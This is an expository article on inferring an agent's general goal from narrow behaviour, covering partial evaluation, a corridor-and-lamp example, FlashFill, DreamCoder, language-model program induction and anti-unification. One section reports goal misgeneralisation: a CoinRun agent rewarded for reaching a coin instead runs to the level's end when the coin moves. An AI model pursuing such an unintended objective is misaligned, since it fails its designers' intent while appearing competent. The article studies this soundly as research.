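# Recovering general goals from specialised behaviour with program generalisation techniques

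## What it means to recover a goal from specialised behaviour

An agent that does one narrow job may be the specialised form of a more general system made up of a planning procedure, a model of the world and a goal. Recovering the goal means working out from the agent's behaviour what the job was for. Versions of this problem arise when programmers reconstruct source code from a compiled program, when machine-learning researchers infer preferences from choices, and when biologists ask what an organ is for. No single research programme covers all of these.

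Human taste buds, for example, respond strongly to sugar and fat, which were the scarcest and most critical foods fifty thousand years ago, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts in the essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). In rich countries calories are now plentiful and often harmful, but taste buds have not changed, and people eat ice cream that contains more sugar and fat than any food their ancestors encountered. Someone deliberately trying to spread their genes would not eat it. Yudkowsky's title borrows a phrase from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. An adaptation-executer runs routines that once helped its ancestors reproduce, whether or not those routines still help.

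A taste for sugar can be described by the goal "reproduce" or the goal "eat sugar and fat". The first explains where the taste came from, but the second is a much better guide to what a person will order. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, call it an error to take evolution's "goal" for the goal of the organism. They also explain when the two will appear to coincide. Behaviour is adaptive today only to the extent that present conditions resemble past ones in the particular respects the adaptation depends on. On an ancestral diet, both goals would have led to much the same meals.

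One reader in the comment thread on *adaptation executers not fitness maximizers* disputes the contrast, comparing it to calling the chess computer Deep Blue an instruction executor and denying that it maximises the value of its position. The reader argues that executing instructions is *how* Deep Blue maximises, and that *how* and *why* are different questions. Others reply that Deep Blue explicitly computes the value of positions, whereas organisms compute nothing about their fitness. They add that a theory rules out very little if it says every creature is trying to maximise expected fitness, including people who choose to have no children. These replies seem right for predicting behaviour, but the objection still points to a difficulty, since executing a routine and pursuing a goal can look exactly alike from the outside.

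### Policies, planners, world models and goals

A *policy* is the complete rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. A *goal* is whatever the agent's behaviour aims at. One can write a goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each state or action. The agent supposedly tries to maximise the total of these numbers over time. One can also write a goal as a utility function over whole outcomes, or as a program that scores them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead uses logical conditions, each of which combines a set of desired states with a time ("now", "next" or "eventually"), and chains them into sequences of sub-goals.

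Between the goal and the policy stands a *planner*, the procedure that turns one into the other. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define it as a function *p* that takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy π, so that

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The planner *p* contains all of the agent's rationality, irrationality and bias, so it can be a poor one. Someone who eats ice cream might want to lose weight and have a poor planner, or might want to eat ice cream and have an excellent planner. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the policy alone is not enough to determine which is true.

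A *world model* predicts what follows from an action. Richens and colleagues define it as an approximation, with bounded error, of the environment's transition function, which is the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Not all agents have an explicit world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of system. Some learn a policy directly from demonstrations without modelling how the environment works, some learn a predictive model to support planning, and some learn both together.

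Richens and colleagues describe how policies, goals and world models are related. Planning produces a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of rewards from behaviour, tries to infer the goal from a policy and a world model. Their theorem recovers the world model from a policy and its goals. They prove that if an agent does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals, its policy determines an approximate model of its environment. The approximation improves as the agent fails less often and handles longer sequences. In the proof, they give the agent either-or goals. The branch it chooses gives information about which was more likely to succeed, and from many such choices one can estimate the transition probabilities.

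That procedure needs an agent that accepts goals as input. An agent built for one job has no such input, so it can't be given the procedure's questions.

### Partial evaluation and the residual program

Specialising a program has an exact meaning in computer science. *Partial Evaluation and Automatic Program Generation* (Jones, Gomard and Sestoft, 1993) explains it using a program with two inputs. Ordinarily one runs the program on both inputs at once, but one can also fix the first input in advance, produce a narrower program, and run that on the second input when it arrives. Producing the narrower program is called *partial evaluation*, and the narrower program is called the *residual program*. The result is the same either way, but the residual program is often much faster, which is the usual reason for specialising a program.

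The stock example is a function that raises *x* to the power *n*. Cook and Lämmel, in *Tutorial on Online Partial Evaluation*, write it recursively:

```
exp(x, n) = if n == 0 then 1 else x * exp(x, n - 1)
```

If we fix *n* at 2 and leave *x* open, the partial evaluator discards the test, since 2 is not 0, and keeps `x * exp(x, 1)`. Since 1 is not 0 either, this becomes `x * (x * exp(x, 0))`. In the last call the test succeeds, so the call becomes 1. The result is `x * x * 1`, which simplifies to `x * x`, a program for squaring with no conditional, no recursion and no mention of *n*. Cook and Lämmel use *n* = 3, which gives one more factor of *x*.

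Working backwards, `x * x` could have come from more than one general program. It could be a power function with its exponent fixed at 2, or a program that evaluates quadratics, *ax*² + *bx* + *c*, with *a* fixed at 1 and the other two coefficients at 0. Only the power function can also produce cubes. So there are two unknowns, the general program and the values of its fixed inputs. Some methods remove one of them by assumption. Explanation-based generalisation, for instance, takes a general theory as given.

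Specialisers vary in how much they erase. In *Partial Evaluation, Whole-Program Compilation*, Fallin and Bernstein (2025) specialise interpreters, which are programs that run other programs, to one fixed program at a time. The output is compiled code, which runs 2.17 times as fast for the JavaScript engine SpiderMonkey and 1.84 times as fast for a Lua interpreter. They point out that bundling the untouched interpreter with a stored copy of its input would also meet the definition of specialisation. The bundle would produce the same results as the optimised code but would be no faster, so they also require that the interpreter's main loop disappear and that every value from the fixed program become a constant. The fixed input would be much easier to recover from the bundle, which still contains it in its original form.

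An agent fits this pattern if one writes it as a general program, `act(goal, world, state)`. Fix the goal and the world, and what remains is a program that takes a state and returns an action, in other words a policy:

$$\pi_{g,w}(s) = \mathrm{act}(g, w, s) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

This is an analogy, not a theorem from the literature on partial evaluation, which is mainly about speed. But it lets us define recovering the goal precisely, as inverting the many-to-one map from *g* to π.

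### A corridor with a lamp

An agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, with a lamp that is always in cell 4. In each cell the agent can step left, step right or stay. Its policy is to step right in cells 0 to 3 and stay in cell 4. With three actions in each of five cells, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible policies. There are infinitely many ways to assign rewards to the cells, so any one planner must map many of these reward functions to the same policy.

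Three candidate goals come to mind: "be at cell 4", "be at the right-hand end" and "be at the lamp". Each is a rule that picks out a target cell from a description of the world, and a simple planner can walk towards whatever cell the rule picks:

```
act(goal, world, state):
    target = goal(world)
    if state < target: step right
    if state > target: step left
    otherwise: stay
```

The rule for the first goal is the constant `4`, the rule for the right-hand end is `world.length - 1`, and the rule for the lamp is `world.lamp`. All three equal 4 in the five-cell corridor. A partial evaluator given any of these goals and the world will therefore replace `target` with 4, so the three residual programs are identical, character for character.

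A fourth hypothesis is that there is no goal and no planner, only a lookup table with five entries, one action for each cell.

The agent is now in a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, with the lamp in cell 2. We assume for the three goals that the agent still has its planner and an accurate description of the new corridor.

| Hypothesis | Starting from cell 3 | Starting from cell 5 |
|---|---|---|
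| "Be at cell 4" | steps right to 4 and stays | steps left to 4 and stays |
| "Be at the right-hand end" | steps right to 6 and stays | steps right to 6 and stays |
| "Be at the lamp" | steps left to 2 and stays | steps left to 2 and stays |
| Lookup table | steps right to 4 and stays | has no entry for cell 5 |

The start in cell 3 distinguishes the lamp and the right-hand end from everything else, but it cannot distinguish "be at cell 4" from the table. That requires the start in cell 5, and even there the table's behaviour depends on how somebody programmed it to handle a missing entry.

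Suppose the designer began with the lamp goal, specialised the program to the five-cell corridor, and shipped only the residual program. Starting from cell 5 in the new corridor, this program steps left to cell 4 and stops, two cells short of the lamp. A more aggressive specialiser might have deleted the "step left" line as dead code, because no cell in the old corridor lies to the right of 4. The agent would then stay in cell 5. The lamp goal explains why the program exists but doesn't predict what it does in the new corridor, just as reproduction explains why people have a taste for sugar but doesn't predict what they do with it.

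*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that bears on whether a frozen routine like this has a goal: a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions began to have different effects. If a heater were rewired to cool the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, so by this test it is not an agent. Its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring, so the paper counts the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. It treats most trained reinforcement-learning policies the same way, because they have stopped learning and only retraining would change them. The equivalent change in the corridor is to swap the left and right controls. Starting from cell 3, the lookup table then sends the agent to cell 0 and keeps it pressed against the wall. If there is a goal here, it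 belongs to the process that filled in the table.

Any pattern of behaviour can be assigned a goal, because there is always some utility function that rewards following the pattern exactly, as the forum post *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* observes. But writing that function down takes at least as much space as writing down the behaviour.

### What the observer has, and what counts as success

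How much an observer can infer about an agent's goal depends partly on the evidence. The weakest evidence is a few observed actions. If an observer watches the corridor agent once, starting from cell 2, they see it step right twice and then stay. They don't know what it would do in cells 0 and 1, so nine policies fit the observation, even before considering goals.

The whole policy is better evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer the whole policy, and they note that watching the person any longer would be pointless, since the observer can already predict every action. But how much the policy reveals about the goal depends on which situations it covers. The whole policy for the five-cell corridor is consistent with all three goals. A policy that covered corridors of every length, with the lamp in every position, would distinguish them, provided the observer also knew the planner.

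The agent's code is potentially the richest evidence, because two programs with the same policy can work very differently inside. If the code contains the planner and the line `world.lamp`, the observer can read the goal from it. If the code is the residual program, the observer finds a 4 and cannot tell from the code which rule produced it.

A recovered goal can be judged by two standards. The first is whether the goal, combined with a planner, predicts what the agent does in new situations. The second is whether it matches the *intended goal*, the one that the designer, demonstrator or user had in mind. These standards are easy to confuse, but they can favour different goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The designers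 rewarded only getting the coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. The paper calls the coin the *intended objective* and the end of the level the *behavioural objective*. A method that recovered "get the coin" from this agent's behaviour would match the intended goal but fail to predict what the agent does, whereas "get to the right-hand end" would predict it.

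The coin had always stood beside a tall wall, so the agent's behavioural objective might have been to reach that wall. After further experiments, the researchers favoured "move right" over "move to the wall".

A match with the intended goal is the harder standard to check, because the relevant fact may lie outside the agent. Yudkowsky gives the example of a screwdriver, which its designer meant for turning screws, but which a murderer may buy as a weapon and a child may use as a chisel. Inspecting the screwdriver doesn't show which of these is its purpose. The standard doesn't apply to taste buds, since evolution has no intentions.

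The observer faces *underdetermination*, which means the evidence fits several goals or programs that differ in new situations. The difference in new situations is essential. Doubling every reward in the corridor gives a different reward function, but it ranks every course of action in the same order, so it makes no practical difference which of the two the observer picks. The choice between the lamp and the right-hand end matters because the two goals lead to different behaviour once somebody moves the lamp.

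Any method that still returns a single answer must be relying on something besides the evidence, which is called its *inductive bias*. Mitchell defined this in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples, a definition that the machine-learning researchers Gordon and desJardins quote and then broaden. They distinguish representational bias, which concerns the hypotheses a method can express, from procedural bias, which concerns how it searches through them. Both are easy to produce in the corridor. A method whose vocabulary has no word for the lamp will never return a rule that mentions it, however much data it is given. A method that tries the shortest rules first will reach `4` before `world.lamp` and stop there, so it will return the wrong goal if the designer cared about the lamp.

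## Synthesising programs from input-output examples

*Inductive synthesis* means constructing a program from examples of what it should do. The program may transform text, or it may score outcomes and so express a goal. The examples are a small sample of behaviour, and many programs fit them. The designers of a synthesiser therefore have to build in an inductive bias to choose among those programs, which makes this field useful for comparing the effects of different biases.

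Millions of people use one such synthesiser, FlashFill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013. A user types the result they want into one or two rows of a column, and FlashFill finds a program that fills in the rest. Gulwani designed the algorithm, described in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (2011), after studying Excel help forums, where users mostly explained what they wanted with examples. One user wanted to extract numbers such as 865-000-0000 from a messy column. An expert's first program took the twelve characters after a closing bracket, and failed on a row with no bracket. The second looked for the first hyphen, and failed on a row with a hyphenated name. The third searched for the pattern ???-???-????, where each question mark stands for any character, and the user was satisfied.

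### How FlashFill works

A FlashFill program builds its output by joining pieces end to end. Each piece is a constant string, a substring of the input, or a loop that repeats such steps. The program can locate the start and end of a substring by counting characters or by describing the surrounding text, as in "just after the second hyphen". These descriptions are sequences of simple tokens, such as "one or more digits" or "a slash", and cannot express alternatives. A program can test the input to choose between several ways of building the output, but only at the top level. One program in Gulwani's paper tests whether a phone number contains three groups of digits and adds the area code 425 in front if it doesn't. The language has no arithmetic or calendar, so no program in it can turn a date into a day of the week.

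Even in this small language, an enormous number of programs fit a single example. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) describes a user who wanted to put "Mr." before each name in a column and gave the example "Roger" → "Mr. Roger". More than 10⁷ FlashFill programs fit it. Some of them take the "r" in "Mr." from the name, either by copying its last letter or by converting its first letter to lower case. A program that uses the first letter would turn "Simon" into "Ms. Simon".

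Listing ten million programs would be too slow, so FlashFill stores them as a graph. The output "Mr. Roger" has nine characters, which gives ten positions counting both ends. Each position is a node with an edge to every later position, for a total of 45 edges. An edge represents a stretch of the output and holds every expression that could produce it. The edge for "M" holds only a constant, because "Roger" contains no "M". The edge for "r" holds a constant and over a thousand ways of extracting the letter from the name. There are 256 routes from the first node to the last, and picking one expression from each edge along any route gives a program that fits the example.

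FlashFill also saves space inside the edges by storing the possible starts and ends of a substring separately, so 100 starts and 100 ends take up 200 entries but represent 10,000 expressions. Computer scientists call the set of all hypotheses that fit the examples a *version space*. *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012) describes an extension of FlashFill that can also look things up in tables, and that typically represented 10²⁰ expressions with a structure of about 600 symbols.

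When the user adds a second example, FlashFill builds a second graph and intersects it with the first. Each node in the new graph is a pair of positions, one from each output, and an edge remains only if the two original edges have an expression in common. The example "Simon" → "Mr. Simon" eliminates every program that takes the "r" from the name, since "Simon" has no "r". "Copy the whole cell" and "copy the first word" still both fit the two examples, but they give different outputs for "Mary Ann".

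When no single recipe fits all the examples, FlashFill sorts them into groups, finds a recipe for each group, and looks for a test that tells the groups apart. Giving every example its own group would always fit, but the resulting lookup table would not generalise, so FlashFill merges groups where it can. If it can't find a test that separates a lone example from the rest, it suggests that the user made a mistake. In Gulwani's illustration, the user had typed "Kimberley, J." for an input spelled "Kimberly". Treating this as a typing error is sensible, but it assumes something about what the user wanted, since someone who wanted to respell that one name would have given the same example.

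### Choosing one program from millions

The last step is to rank the surviving programs. The 2011 version used hand-written rules inspired by Occam's razor, which favoured programs with fewer pieces, substrings over constants, positions identified by the surrounding text over positions found by counting characters, and broad classes of characters over narrow ones. Gulwani reports that users needed at most four rounds of interaction, and usually one if they began with an example of each input format.

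Singh and Gulwani found the hand-written rules much less satisfactory on 175 tasks from help forums and the Excel team, because different tasks call for opposite preferences. In "Mr. Roger", the single letter "r" should be a constant. But when a user abbreviates first names and gives the example "Mark Sipser" → "M.Sipser", the single letter "M" should come from the input. A rule that treats all short pieces of the output the same way will get one of these wrong.

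They therefore trained the ranking on tasks with five examples each. They labelled a program correct if it fitted all five examples and incorrect if it fitted only some. Each program's score was a weighted sum of features such as the length of a substring, whether its neighbours were constants, and how often a pattern occurred in practice. They tuned the weights by gradient descent, which improves them in small steps, so that at least one correct program would outrank every incorrect one.

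Replacing the hand-written rules with a trained ranking reduced the average number of examples needed from 4.17 to 1.48. In one split of the data with 123 test tasks, the trained ranking needed only one example for 91 tasks, while the hand-written rules needed more than one for every task. The true gap may be wider, because each task came with only five examples and the hand-written rules used all five on 72 tasks. The language and the version spaces were the same in both conditions, so the whole improvement came from a better inductive bias.

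FlashFill also has the advantage of access to the rows it has to fill. Gulwani's prototype ran the programs that fit the user's examples on every row and highlighted the cells where their outputs differed. If the programs all gave the same outputs on the spreadsheet's rows, the prototype didn't have to find the one the user had in mind.

### Squares, grue and quus

Suppose the inputs have no such limit and someone gives the example 2 → 4. The rules *x* + 2, 2*x* and *x*² all fit. Adding 3 → 9 eliminates the first two, which give 5 and 6, but *x*² and 5*x* − 6 both fit the two examples. They differ at 0, where *x*² gives 0 and 5*x* − 6 gives −6.

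More examples won't solve this in general. Every rule of the form

$$x^2 + c\,(x-2)(x-3)$$

fits both examples, whatever the value of *c*, because the added term is zero at 2 and at 3. Setting *c* to −1 gives 5*x* − 6. A third example, at 0, would rule out every value of *c* except zero, but one could then multiply the added term by *x* and start again. Any finite list of examples leaves infinitely many polynomials.

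The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a similar problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Call an object "grue" if it is green and somebody examines it before some future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the two descriptions fit the evidence equally well, but they give different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Which description is simpler depends on the basic words we start with. Defining "grue" in terms of "green" and "blue" requires mentioning a date, but so does defining "green" in terms of "grue" and its counterpart "bleen". Likewise, in program synthesis, the instruction to choose the simplest program is incomplete until somebody picks the language that programs are written in.

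Saul Kripke's puzzle, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), is about meaning rather than prediction. It involves a person who has never added numbers as large as 57, and an operation called "quus" that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Everything the person has calculated fits both plus and quus. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus all along. Goodman's puzzle assumes that the unexamined emeralds have some colour, whereas Kripke's sceptic doubts that there was a definite intended rule to find.

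The forum user's messy column is a mild case of this. Gulwani points out that the expert could have required digits in the pattern ???-???-????, or even 865 as the first three characters, and the spreadsheet might have come out the same. The user may never have had a view about which of these programs was right. The choice doesn't matter here because the program only has to handle the rows in that spreadsheet, but it would matter for a goal that somebody later applies to new situations.

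### Where each bias helps and where it misleads

A restricted language helps when its designers have correctly anticipated the tasks. If we allow only rules of the form *ax* + *b*, the examples 2 → 4 and 3 → 9 have exactly one solution, 5*x* − 6, so two examples are enough if the user meant a rule of that form. If the user meant *x*², the synthesiser still returns 5*x* − 6, with no sign of ambiguity. Only a further example such as 0 → 0 reveals the problem, because no rule in the language fits all three.

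One of Gulwani's colleagues wanted to use FlashFill to count visits to web pages in a directory called "pictures". FlashFill's language had no token for the word "pictures", but the tool still filled in the column correctly, using a program that counted slashes. All the picture links in the data, and no others, had six. A picture stored one folder higher would have had five slashes, and the program would have missed it. As in CoinRun, the wrong rule fit the data by coincidence, but here the intended rule was not among the candidates because FlashFill's language could not express it.

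Preferring the shortest program gives the right answer for the two squares examples in ordinary notation, since `x*x` is shorter than `5*x-6`. After the first example alone it is no help, because `x+2`, `2*x` and `x*x` are equally short. There is also a mathematical argument for it, which Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, adapt from work in the 1980s. Before looking at any examples, assign each program *f* a prior probability *p*(*f*), with shorter programs getting more. Then draw *N* inputs at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, every program that agrees with the target on all *N* inputs has an error rate of at most

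$$\frac{\ln(1/p(f)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

With 100 inputs and δ = 0.05, a program whose prior probability is one in a thousand has an error rate of at most about 10%. If the prior probability is one in a billion, the limit is about 24%. But the bound depends on the program's prior probability, not its length, so it would work just as well for someone who had assigned high probabilities to long programs in advance. It also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the examples, so if every training level has the coin at the end, the guarantee covers only levels with the coin at the end. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity has further difficulties when the hypothesis is a planner together with a reward function.

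A trained ranking can capture regularities that program length does not, such as people's habit of abbreviating first names, but it is misleading when a user wants something unusual. For example, a French speaker might give "Mark Sipser" → "M.Sipser" with "M." short for "Monsieur". A ranking trained on ordinary requests would probably turn "Louis Johnson" into "L.Johnson" instead of "M.Johnson".

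### Learning the language from earlier tasks

A synthesiser can change its programming language instead of ranking programs in a fixed one. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) introduced a system that starts with a few basic operations and adds new ones as it solves tasks. The system repeats three phases. In the first, it searches for programs that solve the training tasks, guided by a neural network. In the second, it rewrites its solutions in equivalent forms, looks for parts they share, and adds a part to its library if this reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions. In the third, it trains the network on past solutions and on random programs built from the library.

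DreamCoder found one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number. Both apply an operation to each element, a pattern programmers call `map`. DreamCoder added `map` to its library, and later programs could use it in a single step. It eventually learned to sort lists with a program of five function calls. The same program written in the original operations needs 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

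On 108 text-editing problems from a synthesis competition, with ten minutes per problem, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% after training on 128 other tasks. This is a large gain in finding programs that fit the examples. DreamCoder treats shorter programs as more probable, so adding an operation to its library also changes which programs it favours. A library learned from geometry would make *x*² a likely rule, while one learned from invoices, where price times quantity less a discount is a common calculation, might favour 5*x* − 6. This is loosely analogous to Goodman's answer to his riddle, which was that we should prefer "green" because people have used it successfully in many past predictions. Both approaches rely on new problems resembling old ones.

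That reliance is also the weak point. Palmarini, Lucas and Siddharth (2024), in *Bayesian Program Learning by Decompiling Amortized Knowledge*, note that compression can overlook an operation essential to new tasks because it is rare or absent in the solutions to old ones. They changed only how DreamCoder picks additions to its library, favouring operations that the neural network predicts will be used, including on tasks it has not yet solved. When the gap was widest during training, their version beat the original by 13.25% on held-out list tasks and by over 17% in three other domains where the systems write deterministic programs. There was no such difference in text editing, and the gap generally narrowed later in training. The figures are rough because the experiments used three random seeds, but the pattern fits the explanation, since the network's predictions should matter most when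 there are few solutions to compress.

Other successors improve the search for shared parts. Palmarini and colleagues describe Stitch, which is much faster than DreamCoder, and Babble, which can recognise that two differently written pieces of code do the same thing. Babble uses anti-unification, which finds a general expression that has several others as special cases. All of these systems make some programs shorter without ruling any out. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) considers learning a language that may be less expressive than the starting language, which brings back the benefits and risks of a restricted language.

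### Assuming a helpful teacher

*Pragmatic synthesis* differs from the methods described so far by taking into account why the user chose these examples and not others. It assumes that the user chose them to be informative, much as listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be helpful.

Suppose the candidates are *x* + 2, 2*x* and *x*², all equally likely, and that the teacher can give one example, either at 0 or at 2. The teacher gives 2 → 4, which fits all three. A literal learner therefore gives each rule a probability of one third. A pragmatic learner also considers what the teacher could have given instead. A teacher who meant *x* + 2 could have given 0 → 2, which fits no other candidate, whereas the only alternative for a teacher who meant 2*x* or *x*² was 0 → 0, which fits both.

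We assume the teacher picks each example in proportion to the chance that a literal learner would then guess the rule correctly. If the rule is *x* + 2, that chance is 1/3 for 2 → 4 and 1 for the other example, so the teacher gives 2 → 4 a quarter of the time. For each of the other two rules, the chances are 1/3 and 1/2, so the teacher gives 2 → 4 two fifths of the time. By Bayes' rule, when the learner sees 2 → 4, the probability of *x* + 2 drops to about 24%, and the other two rise to about 38% each.

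The inference is sound if the teacher chose the example with the learner in mind, but spreadsheet users often don't. Gulwani warns that a synthesiser can't expect representative examples in the first round, and in Singh and Gulwani's cases the user fills in the top row. "Roger" came first in the column, and its final "r" was an accident. The assumption is even less safe for an agent doing a narrow job, because the agent isn't trying to teach.

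### Language models as a source of bias

Large language models can propose programs in a general language such as Python, and the code and text they were trained on bias which programs they propose. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by giving 18 models ten input-output examples of each of 1,114 hidden Python functions. A model could then try further inputs, up to a total of 30 examples. It could also submit a program, at most twice, to a testing tool that searched for an input on which the program and the hidden function gave different outputs. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on 52.7% of the functions. Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest.

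A second measurement bears more directly on underdetermination. Wei and colleagues looked at the first program that o3-mini wrote for each problem, before any feedback from the testing tool. Of these programs, 67.6% fitted the ten initial examples but only 38.9% passed the testing tool, so more than four in ten of those that fitted all the examples were wrong.

A program counts as "wrong" here if it behaves differently from the hidden function, even if it does what the function's programmer intended. In one case the task was to check whether all the elements of a list were distinct. The model's program compared them pair by pair. The hidden function put them into a set, a Python data structure that cannot hold certain kinds of element, so it raised an error on a list containing such elements. The model's program failed the test because it did not raise the error. The hidden function's programmer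 probably did not want the error either, but the benchmark measures how well a model recovers the function's behaviour, including any that is accidental.

Wei and colleagues also ran a version in which the models saw the function's real name, such as `is_palindrome`. Every model did better. The success rate of o3-mini rose to 59.5%, and that of Llama-3.1-405B from 26.7% to 38.6%. A name is evidence of the programmer's intent that doesn't come from the function's behaviour.

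Chan and Cotterell use a language model as a prior over programs. Their method samples many programs from the model, discards those that don't fit the examples, and groups the rest by their outputs on a fixed set of test inputs. It then queries the input whose correct output should be most informative, and repeats until one group holds more than half the probability.

If the four arithmetic rules *x* + 2, 2*x*, *x*² and 5*x* − 6 are equally likely, asking about 2 provides no information, since all four give 4. Asking about 3 gives 5, 6, 9 and 9, which provides 1.5 bits of information on average. Asking about 1 gives 3, 2, 1 and −1, so a single answer provides 2 bits and identifies the rule. Chan and Cotterell prove that, in general, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of the target's prior probability. If every answer is guaranteed to provide at least one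 bit, a target group with a prior probability of 1 in 1,024 takes at most ten questions.

They compared this with CodeARC's own method, in which the language model chooses its queries and when to stop. Both methods used the version of the benchmark without function names, and the table gives the share of functions each recovered starting from ten examples.

| Language model | Model alone | With Chan and Cotterell's method |
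|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 12.5% | 17.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29.9% | 41.5% |
| Olmo3-7B | 11.3% | 33.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 26.4% | 22.6% |

Five of the six models improved with the new method, even though CodeARC's method had two uses of the testing tool and the new method had none. The models are small, so the results may not carry over to the strongest ones. Picking the most informative question mainly reduced the number of questions, and other ways of picking questions within the same method led to about the same accuracy.

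The prior partly limited accuracy. For every model, the group of programs with the highest initial probability was correct far less often than that probability implied. Chan and Cotterell prove that, with exact probabilities, their method returns a wrong group only if that group began with a higher probability than the target and fitted every answer received. An overconfident prior makes this common because the method stops querying too soon. They add that the benchmark's functions may not be the ones people would find most plausible, so the same priors might perform better if tested against human intentions.

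*Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (2025) found that having a language model propose hypotheses and then test them brought its performance on rules for transforming lists close to that of people. The bottleneck here was different, as the model often failed to propose a good enough hypothesis. Like FlashFill, *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) uses the inputs the program will have to handle as additional evidence.

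Asking questions is the most reliable of these remedies, but it requires someone or something that can answer, and different sources can imply different goals. On a CoinRun level with the coin moved, the trained agent's behaviour would suggest a different goal from the designers' answer.

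## Anti-unification: the common structure of several programs

Program synthesis starts from inputs and outputs, but sometimes an observer also has several narrow programs or recorded sequences of actions that look like versions of one another. *Anti-unification* compares such expressions and computes a more general one that includes them all as special cases. Gordon Plotkin and John Reynolds introduced it independently in 1970, as part of early attempts to automate inductive reasoning. *Anti-unification and Generalization* (Cerna and Kutsia, 2023) describes it as the counterpart of unification, a foundational operation in automated theorem proving that fills in variables to make two expressions equal. Anti-unification instead replaces the parts where two expressions differ with variables.

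### The algorithm of Plotkin and Reynolds

Suppose an observer records a robot on two occasions and writes down what it did:

```
seq(goto(r1), press(red, r1))
seq(goto(r2), press(red, r2))
```

Here `seq` means "do the first thing, then the second", and `press(red, r1)` means "press the red button in room 1". The algorithm compares the two expressions from the outside in and applies three rules:

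1. If both expressions begin with the same symbol, keep the symbol and compare their arguments pair by pair. A symbol with no arguments, such as `red`, simply stays.
2. If the symbols differ, put a new variable in that place and record which pair of expressions it stands for.
3. If the same pair of differing expressions has come up before, reuse its variable.

Ayala-Rincón, Dias Lima and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Unification Completeness Analysis in PVS*, give a compact version that Gérard Huet published in 1976. Writing au(*s*, *t*) for the result of comparing *s* and *t*,

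$$\mathrm{au}(s,t) = \begin{cases} f(\mathrm{au}(s_1,t_1),\dots,\mathrm{au}(s_m,t_m)) & \text{if } s = f(s_1,\dots,s_m) \text{ and } t = f(t_1,\dots,t_m) \\ \varphi(s,t) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where φ assigns a different variable to each different pair. On the robot's two behaviours, the comparison runs as follows.

| Pair | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|
| `seq(…)` and `seq(…)` | keeps `seq` and compares the arguments |
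| `goto(r1)` and `goto(r2)` | keeps `goto` |
| `r1` and `r2` | introduces `X` and records the pair |
| `press(red, r1)` and `press(red, r2)` | keeps `press` |
| `red` and `red` | keeps `red` |
| `r1` and `r2` | finds the pair in its records and reuses `X` |

The result is

```
seq(goto(X), press(red, X))
```

or "go to a room and press the red button there". Without the third rule the result would be `seq(goto(X), press(red, Y))`, which also covers going to the kitchen and pressing a button in the cellar.

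The order within a pair matters. Suppose the robot had a remote control. In one program it went to room 1 and pressed the red button in room 2, and in the other it went to room 2 and pressed the red button in room 1. The pairs would be (r1, r2) and (r2, r1), which get different variables, so the result would again be `seq(goto(X), press(red, Y))`. This generalisation omits the fact that the robot never pressed a button in the room it was in, because the language cannot express "a different room".

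One expression is more general than another if replacing its variables can produce the other. Several templates cover both original behaviours, including `seq(goto(X), press(Y, Z))`, `seq(X, Y)` and plain `X`. The algorithm returns the *least general generalisation*, which is the template that covers both and is more specific than any other that does. For simple expressions like these there is exactly one, apart from variable names, and the algorithm finds it in time proportional to the size of the expressions. If there are more than two expressions, it can compare the first result with the third expression, and so on.

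Anti-unification always returns a template, unlike unification, which can fail. If two programs have nothing in common, the template is just the variable `X`. The existence of a template is therefore no evidence that the programs came from a common source, and we have to check how much structure the template contains.

Ayala-Rincón and colleagues work out what is needed for a computer-checked proof that the rules always find a least general generalisation. An earlier computer-checked proof showed that the rules produce correct generalisations, and over 90% of the effort went into two steps that look trivial on paper: keeping a symbol that is the same on both sides, and reusing a variable.

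### What stays fixed

The word `red` stays in the template because it never varied. If the robot later goes to room 3 and presses a blue button, the template becomes `seq(goto(X), press(Y, X))`. The method ignores frequency, so a single blue button removes the colour permanently, however many red ones the robot presses. If an observer writes "blue" by mistake, the template changes in the same way.

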